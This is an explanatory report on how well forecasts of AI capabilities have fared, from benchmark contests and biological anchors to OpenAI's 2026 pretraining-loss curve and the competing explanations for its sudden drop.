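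People outside OpenAI had to work from published scaling laws. One forecaster predicted GPT-4's loss, then predicted its MMLU score from a straight line relating loss to MMLU scores in earlier models. According to *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4*, the predicted loss was 1.87 per word, while GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4 percent implied a loss of about 1.85 on the same line, so GPT-4 did slightly better than expected. This is weak evidence about GPT-4's actual loss, because the comparison infers it from the test score.

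### Forecasting contests

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. The forecasters used a platform called Hypermind and made predictions for the end of June in each of the next four years. These were the results for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
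| MATH (high-school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam-style questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50 percent until 2025. Some of the error could be due to weak incentives, since the average payout was about $20 per question, and to the platform's limit on how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, an experienced forecasting group, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The group put a score of 50 percent at roughly the 75th percentile for 2026, and the actual score reached that level in 2022.

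The jump on MATH came from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, produced many solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer. According to *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), this voting added almost 17 points, while using the 540-billion-parameter version instead of the 62-billion one added 7. A forecaster who knew exactly how large the next models would be could still have badly underestimated the score.

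Steinhardt then registered personal forecasts for June 2023. For MATH, one approach was to extrapolate the trend. Scores had risen by 2.9 points a month, which would lead to 85 percent a year later. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early gain, so Steinhardt assumed 60 percent of the previous speed and got 71 percent. A second approach was to list possible improvements:

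- A better way of choosing among solutions might add 8 points.
- More training on mathematics might add 5 points.
- A better balance between model size and data might add 4 points.
- Better prompting might add 3 to 5 points.
- A larger model might add a couple of points.

Steinhardt thought a total gain of 21 points was about as likely as not if a large company worked on the problem, which also led to 71 percent. The final forecast was slightly higher because the median forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, was 74 percent.

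| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind's median in July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Actual | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Both results were well within Steinhardt's range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the gain on MMLU came mainly from scaling, in the form of GPT-4. The gain on MATH came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on step-by-step solutions. Steinhardt had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data as well. A better way of choosing among solutions did appear and added about 10 points, but it used training data that the contest didn't allow. Another system reached 84.3 percent soon afterwards by running code, which also broke the rules. These rules changed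 the outcome by more than most of the forecasters' errors in this round.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and some of them superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

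| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four of these failures, so they are not independent. On the 38 questions resolved so far, many of them about other subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not cautious about every technology.

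Forecasts of AI progress haven't always been too low. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated progress. More recent one-year forecasts have often been close. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60 percent, and the result was 72.6 percent. The forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low.

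### Fitting curves to test scores

Statistical forecasts use a fitted curve instead of judgment. The most direct method, which Owen used in 2024, relates test scores to training compute. Another common method predicts loss from compute, then the score from the loss. Ruan and colleagues (2024) combined public models' scores on many tests into a few underlying measures of ability, which can help predict scores on other tests.

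Averages over many tests are easier to predict than single tests, because some of the errors cancel. If forecasts for 25 tests each had an independent error of about 10 points, the error in the average would be about 2 points. Errors with a common cause, such as a new training method that improves every score, don't cancel.

Performance on a single test is often unpredictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues found that only a minority of scaling laws for individual tasks extrapolate reliably. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40 percent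 will pick it if the other three options get 20 percent each, but will get the question wrong if one of them gets 50 percent. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of every option will change, not just that of the correct one.

### Two curves through the same points

Scores can't rise above 100 percent, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve. A common version is

score = floor + range · o / (1 + o)

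where the floor is the score from guessing, the range is the distance from there to the ceiling, and o grows by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. While o is small, the score rises by nearly that factor each time. The curve bends once o approaches 1, and then levels off near the ceiling.

Small models are usually on the early part of the curve, where the ceiling makes almost no difference. Two curves for a test on which guessing scores zero illustrate this. Curve A has a ceiling of 100 percent, and its o is 1/12 for the largest small model and grows fourfold with each tenfold increase in compute. Curve B has a ceiling of 30 percent, and its o is 0.34 for the same model and grows 4.5-fold for the same tenfold increase.

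| Compute, relative to the largest small model | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1/10 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 25% | 18% |
| 100 | 57% | 26% |

The curves differ by about 0.1 points or less for all three small models. On a test of 1,000 questions, random error in the largest model's score would be about 0.8 points, so no realistic amount of testing would show which curve was right. At 10 times the compute, the curves are 7 points apart, and at 100 times, one predicts more than twice the score of the other. To choose between them, the forecaster needs either a larger model or an independent reason to believe in a particular ceiling, because both curves fit the small models about equally well.

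### What newer methods can predict

Hu and colleagues also compared their forecasting network with S-shaped curves. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the curves, even though the curves used the model's true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

The error of 3.56 points is less impressive than it sounds because most of the models were small and some of their scores varied little. The curves were off by an average of 3.6 points on MMLU, compared with 3.9 points for always guessing the training set's average score. On models from different families, including one that isn't a pure transformer, the curves' errors were about four times as large as on models like those used to fit them. The neural network was much less affected by the switch to different families. Its uncertainty estimates were also realistic, since intervals meant to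 contain 80 percent of results contained 77.6 percent.

Patel and colleagues instead run a model over expert-written solutions and record how well it predicts each token, giving extra weight to informative tokens such as rare ones. A model may give high probability to the right steps before it can solve the problem alone, so the measure can show progress while the test score is still near zero. In a comparison of 18 models on six hard tests, a combination of such measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The measures also had roughly half the error of other methods in forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute, though OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 covered an increase of at least 1,000-fold.

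Developers deciding how much compute to buy may care more about the best achievable score than the average one. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of post-trained models. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped boundary meant to lie above 98 percent of the models at each level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary score was 83 percent for following instructions, 54 percent for the hardest problems in MATH and 42 percent for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

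Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below it was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. But an error of 2 points can mean that 4 percent of new models exceeded the boundary, twice as many as intended. Even a boundary that ignored compute had an average error of only 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The tests also used only amounts of compute within the earlier models' range, so they show that the boundary was fairly stable over time, but not that it can be extended to larger models.

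The boundary for mathematics kept rising at the same level of compute, so forecasts based on older models were too low. After pretraining alone, models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on mathematics. This fits the results of Steinhardt's contest, in which scaling accounted for most of the gain on MMLU, while MATH scores depended heavily on what developers did with a model after general pretraining. Compute predicts scores better on tests of knowledge than on tests where new training methods can quickly raise them.

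### Biological anchors

Some forecasters have used scale to predict when AI will become transformative, often defined as changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The most influential attempt was Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funding organization Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system, using biology as a guide, and then when someone could afford that much. The main version of the argument has seven steps:

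1. The human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A transformative model would need about ten times as much, or 10¹⁶, for each second of thinking at human speed.
2. If the model resembled current neural networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
3. The number of training examples it needs follows a scaling law, K · P^α, where P is the number of parameters and K and α come from experiments.
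4. Each example lasts for some "horizon", the amount of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback. This could be a second for predicting a word, or years for learning to run a company.
5. Multiplying the compute per second, the horizon in seconds and the number of examples gives the training compute.
6. Better methods reduce this requirement each year.
7. Cheaper chips and larger budgets increase the compute that a developer can afford. The forecast is the probability, for each year, that the affordable amount exceeds the requirement.

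Cotra considered the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty. The median requirement was about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons and 10³⁸ for long ones, a ten-million-fold difference. Even the lower figure equals about 32 million years of experience at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Cotra averaged these estimates with three others, based on the computation performed by evolution, the size of the human genome, and the brain's computation over a person's early life. Cotra also left a 10 percent chance that all of them were too low. This gave a median date of around 2050 for when the necessary compute would become affordable, though building the system could take longer.

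Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, criticized the report, arguing that the brain's computation is poor evidence of how much a machine needs because a new approach could change the requirement completely. He thought researchers would probably find such an approach well before 2050. A related objection is that biology can at best provide an upper limit, since people may find more efficient methods than evolution did. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and that its figure for improvements in methods rested on little evidence. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model understated uncertainty because it used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates.

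### How the forecast looks in 2026

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a 15 percent chance that it arrives by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. The main reasons for the change were surprisingly fast progress, a lower standard for what counts as transformative, and a greater chance that training with short horizons would be enough.

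Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can score the date itself. It now looks late to many forecasters, but that only compares one forecast with another. The growth rates behind it can be checked, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, does so using a comparison by John Crox with figures from Epoch AI:

| Growth per year | Assumed by Cotra | Later estimate |
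|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× (implied by the other figures) | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the error in Cotra's forecast of effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative system, reasoning that researchers could not directly optimize for something nobody had built. Cotra acknowledged in the report having spent the least time on this part of the model.

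The forecast is sensitive to growth rates because it covers many orders of magnitude. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, effective compute growing at a constant 3.6× a year would take 13 years to reach 10³¹ FLOP and 26 years to reach 10³⁸. At 10.7× a year, it would take 7 and 14 years respectively. Cotra's median was later than the 3.6× figures suggest, partly because the model limited how far methods could improve. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, with a median of 2043. Crox recalculated it with Epoch AI's figures and got a median of 2030.

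This account is simpler than the evidence supports. The estimate of 3× a year for better methods is very uncertain. A reader's comment published by Astral Codex Ten also notes that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of progress in methods. Tracking effective compute has held up better than one would expect from Yudkowsky's criticism, since no new approach has yet replaced large neural networks. But his expectation of earlier dates now looks more accurate than Cotra's original median.

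The anchors remain almost untested. If methods have improved 3× a year, Grok 4's training in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is still a hundredth of the lowest of the main medians, so the absence of transformative AI is only weak evidence about whether the anchors were right. Newer models of AI timelines use measurements of AI systems instead of the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, combines projections based on how much AI speeds up programming, AI companies' revenue, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

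Cotra has continued to make forecasts that can be checked sooner. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI systems would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. The longest measured figure was then just under 5 hours. By early March the prediction already seemed much too conservative, as Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Cotra also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving the easier ones about an 80 percent chance of being achieved by December and the harder ones about 20 percent. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives their status in mid-August:

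| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | achieved | match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | not achieved |
| Logistics | organize a child's birthday party | unclear | organize a wedding for 100 guests | not achieved |
| Video | make a coherent four-minute story | close | make a film of festival standard | not achieved |
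| Game design | make a simple two-hour game | probably achieved | make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | not achieved |
| Mathematics | solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | achieved | write a paper for a top journal | unclear |

Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. Still, the predicted probabilities don't look badly wrong. If they were accurate, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be complete by the end of December. Cotra also notes that the tasks had to be easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

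### The skeptics' record

Skeptics of scaling have rarely given dates and numbers, which makes their record harder to score. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" came close in 2021. It reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms, not just larger models. Minerva's results support the claim that size alone has limits, since an almost ninefold increase in parameters added only 7 points. But the better methods arrived within about 15 months, so anyone who took the warning to mean that progress would be slow was wrong.

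Steinhardt was skeptical about MATH too, and in 2021 he found the forecast of more than 50 percent by 2025 surprisingly high. Superforecasters were even further off about the Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025 and several earned perfect scores in July 2026.

Gary Marcus's 2022 claim that language models would hit a wall did not specify a benchmark or a date, but test scores from the following year are evidence against it. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 86.4 percent on MMLU and from 48.1 to 67.0 percent on HumanEval. Marcus could reply that such tests don't measure real understanding, but a forecast that no test result could contradict is of little use for predicting capabilities. Some skeptics have changed their minds. *Updating my AI timelines*, by a writer who had become known for expecting slow progress, gives earlier dates than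 the writer had previously expected, on the grounds that the obstacles to human-level reasoning in language models were much weaker than they had seemed.

Cautious forecasts have been more accurate for some abilities than for others. In Steinhardt's first contest, progress fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which tested recognition of deliberately altered images. In August 2026, Cotra was still confident that no AI system had organized a wedding from start to finish, and she attributed this to weak reliability and judgment. Organizing a wedding takes months and depends on other people, whereas a program can check the answer to a competition problem immediately.

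## Did the gains from pretraining continue after GPT-4?

Pretraining kept improving language models after GPT-4, but at OpenAI the improvement came in bursts. Loss figures the company published in November 2026 show little net change between GPT-4 and late 2025, then a steep fall. Models became more capable throughout because developers had also begun using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering.

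### Reports of a slowdown

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that AI companies were disappointed with the next generation of large models they were training. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company earlier that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

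Most of the coverage blamed failing scaling laws without separating two possibilities. Loss might have fallen less than the laws predicted, which would mean the laws had failed. Or loss might have fallen as predicted while users noticed less improvement than they had hoped for, which the laws don't predict either way.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI judged the model less by public benchmarks than by its loss on held-out data, such as OpenAI's own code. The model was much less likely to have seen private code during training than public test questions.

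Measured by loss, the larger model, GPT-4.5, improved on GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5's loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, while the loss of GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was still close to GPT-4's.

In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-4.5 also scored higher on tests than GPT-4o, the company's standard model of 2024. It scored 71 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 54 percent, and 37 percent on a high-school mathematics competition, up from 9 percent. But o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, scored 80 and 87 percent on the same two tests. GPT-4.5 also cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within five months. A bigger pretraining run still produced a better model, but by then reinforcement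 learning was producing larger gains for much less money.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Developers train such models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning and an answer, the program checks the answer, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful chains more likely. When people use the model, it writes at similar length, so it uses more computation on each question.

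If a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem in 5 percent of its attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and reinforcement learning can reward whatever it did on the successful attempt. Repeated over many problems, this can make rare successes common without teaching the model many new facts. Pretraining still mattered because a model that never succeeds leaves reinforcement learning with nothing to reward. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) similarly describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and post-training as letting the model use it.

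To measure the effect, researchers needed a scale that covers both weak and strong models. Any single benchmark is too hard for the former or too easy for the latter. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. The statistical idea comes from educational testing. In the version that Epoch AI used for a related index of mathematical ability, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

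P = σ(a_j (θ_i − b_j))

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. When a_j is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a unit better succeeds 73 percent of the time. A fitting program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, provided that other models link the tests. Epoch AI stretches the resulting scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

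Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: ECI, the mathematics index, an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, and the time horizon. The time horizon, maintained by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and compared how well they predicted the following months.

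On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain. The cause is also somewhat unclear, because developers increased reinforcement learning, the length of reasoning and the computation spent on each answer over the same few months.

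Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training for. The benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. But the three measures on which progress did accelerate are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

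### OpenAI's loss curve

None of these measures isolates pretraining, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that do. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to track loss and use it in shared safety standards, with limits that each company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

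The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase before post-training. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, which means the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 percent. These losses are much lower than those in the early scaling studies, partly because code is more predictable than prose.

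The curve shows little net progress for almost three years after GPT-4, except for GPT-4.5. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2's loss was far below GPT-5.2's. An unreleased internal OpenAI model had an even lower loss.

Raschka took the chart as confirmation that pretraining had never plateaued and had only become less fashionable than reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase concluded from the same chart that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The second reading fits the models most people were using in those years. But OpenAI did lower the loss when it trained a bigger model, GPT-4.5, so the flat stretch in the chart is poor evidence that pretraining had reached a limit.

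Pachocki's chart also labels levels of loss with particular abilities. One label appears to refer to a mathematical result that gw, a commenter on LessWrong, calls "NS", probably the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. From the labels, gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shared its pretraining solved it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on the loss axis. This is a strong objection to using the chart as a forecast. Someone who knew in 2023 that loss would drop by 0.1 would still not have known what a model with that loss could do. Du and colleagues' loss thresholds have the same limitation, as does OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4, which covered only problems that smaller models could sometimes solve. Forecasters can use loss to estimate how much better the next model will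 predict text, but they have to rely on judgment to predict whether it will have an ability that no existing model has.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

METR's researchers fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' pretraining losses, joining them at the date that gave the best fit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded the unreleased internal model.

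The ratio is too uncertain to justify a decimal place, because the later line covers only about nine months and the earlier slope is so close to zero that a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. An earlier slope of 0.039 instead of 0.022 would cut the ratio from seven to four. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). On any of these fits, loss fell further in nine months than it had in the preceding three years.

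A scaling law relates loss to compute, not to the calendar, and OpenAI published the losses by date. (Raschka asked for the same chart with training FLOP along the bottom.) Still, the two slopes can be compared with what an older law would predict. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law for compute, with its exponent of 0.050, a loss of 0.91 should fall over one year by these amounts:

| Growth in effective compute over the year | What it represents | Expected fall in loss |
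|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | what METR's earlier slope implies | 0.022 |
| 5× | usual growth in training compute, no better methods | 0.070 |
| 15× | the same, with methods improving 3× a year | 0.115 |
| 45× | the same, with methods improving 9× a year | 0.157 |

By this estimate, 2023 to 2025 were the anomalous years, because loss fell much more slowly than the usual growth in compute would have produced. The pace in 2026 is only about a third faster than the usual growth in compute and methods together would produce. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their scaling law to web text and included no minimum loss, so it probably overstates how much loss should fall on code. The comparison is still good enough to show that the slow years and the fast year each need explaining.

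Delayed human research could explain both. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that had accumulated, and then trained larger models with the computing power it had built up. Outsiders estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months, so OpenAI had time for another in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

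gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not as established fact, and it does have arithmetic on its side. From GPT-4's release to November 2026, METR's two lines add up to a fall of about 0.18. Steady 15-fold growth under Kaplan and colleagues' law would have produced about 0.36. OpenAI could therefore have been catching up with the old trend for the whole of 2026 without ever reaching it.

The explanation that worries people more is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speedup to help from AI. If the same help doubled the pace of OpenAI's research, so that its methods improved 9× a year instead of 3×, the table gives a fall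 of 0.157, almost exactly METR's figure. The match is partly luck, because all the inputs are uncertain, but it shows that modest help from AI would be enough to produce a fall of that size if OpenAI had no backlog to draw on.

METR's evidence comes from a different company and consists mostly of ability tests rather than measurements of loss. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't weigh it, so the case for AI-assisted research depends heavily on METR's judgment.

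Some of the change could also come from how the loss was measured. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, which makes tokens longer on average and raises the loss per token. If tokens became 5 percent longer and the model predicted the underlying text equally well, its loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96, enough to hide two years of progress at METR's earlier rate. An uncorrected switch could therefore make the slow years look slower than they were. It couldn't explain the drop in loss in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, this time to one with shorter tokens.

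The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, partly because OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models have been trained with more emphasis on code. A model trained on a larger share of code would do better on this test without improving as much at anything else. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. The small size matters less when comparing models, because they are all tested on the same passages and an unusually hard one raises all their losses. But a small sample from one company's codebase may represent a narrow range of programming, and improvement on it may not match improvement on text in general.

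Researchers could distinguish most of these explanations if they had each model's training compute and its loss per character, rather than per token, on several kinds of text. If the 2026 models had simply used far more compute, their losses would lie on the same smooth curve as those of earlier models when plotted against training FLOP. Better methods would put the later models' losses below that curve. Researchers would still need internal records to tell which improvements people made on their own and which they made with AI assistance.

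### Anthropic's curve and the case against loss

Anthropic, whose chief science officer Jared Kaplan was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on December 4 with its own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. They find the speedup less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared.

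A rough comparison of the two companies' curves helps distinguish between the rival explanations. A peculiarity of OpenAI's test text or tokenizer would not make Anthropic's curve fall faster, which is evidence against a pure measurement artifact. Anthropic's steady earlier decline suggests that pretraining was still producing gains for a company that kept working on it, which supports the view that OpenAI's flat stretch came from a problem specific to OpenAI. Both curves fell faster in the same year, as they would if AI were speeding up research, but a general increase in computing power would have the same effect.

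In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also states that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than about 10²⁶ FLOP. This limit is about five times the outside estimate for GPT-4 and a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. If Anthropic had started from GPT-4's compute in March 2023 and increased it fivefold every year, it would have passed 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the spring of 2026. Most of these models' improvement over GPT-4 must therefore have come from better methods, including reinforcement learning, rather than larger training runs. This also suggests that forecasts can go wrong if they use the industry's largest training run as a guide to its most capable model.

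Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objection to basing a limit on AI development on loss is that it describes the model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect any later changes. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released eleven months after GPT-4o, had a similar loss but scored 149 on ECI, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. That 22-point difference is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

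That comparison also limits what Pachocki's labels can mean, because GPT-4o and o3 share the same loss, yet one may have the ability listed beside it while the other doesn't. The earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities doesn't extend to models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

Two OpenAI models make a striking example but can't show how large the effect usually is. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated it from 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model on text published after all of them had been trained, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

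ECI = a + b · loss + c · release date

The constant c, the yearly improvement among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of that yearly improvement (52 percent, interval 35 to 75) would have continued if loss had stayed constant. The equation accounted for 90 percent of the variation in ECI.

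Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which is a big assumption. If a cap blocked progress in pretraining, companies would move people and chips into post-training. Improvement at constant loss might then speed up, or it might slow down if reinforcement learning depends on ever better base models. The date term is also ambiguous because it includes anything that improved over time without lowering loss, such as training data better suited to benchmark questions.

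Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the choice among them made little difference to the main result. These findings also bear on Ord's criticism, since they make it less likely that measuring on code badly misrepresents how models rank. But they don't test whether OpenAI's curve would bend in the same place on ordinary prose.

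Companies could also manipulate a loss limit. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite because it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, yet it could be as capable as any other model. A company is unlikely to do anything this crude, but subtler versions would be harder for outsiders to detect.

### Breaks at different times

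If lower loss makes models more capable, a sharp fall in loss should speed up the growth in capability scores. The dates don't line up:

| Measure | When it sped up | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, OpenAI's models | mid to late 2024 | about 2× |
| ECI, Anthropic's models | late 2025 | about 2× |
| Loss, OpenAI's models | February 2026 | 4× to 10× |
| Loss, Anthropic's models | 2026 | less clear |

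The two ECI rows come from nostalgebraist (2024), *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread to which this analysis was added after METR's report on Anthropic. The top ECI score across all companies began rising faster only once, in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which took the lead. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor and its models took the lead.

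nostalgebraist suggests that both companies went through the same transition, to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic simply went through it later. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because they were not yet good enough, so there is less reason to credit them with a similar one at Anthropic. The argument depends on sparse and noisy data, and a similar factor of two doesn't prove a similar cause. It does give METR's interpretation a serious competitor.

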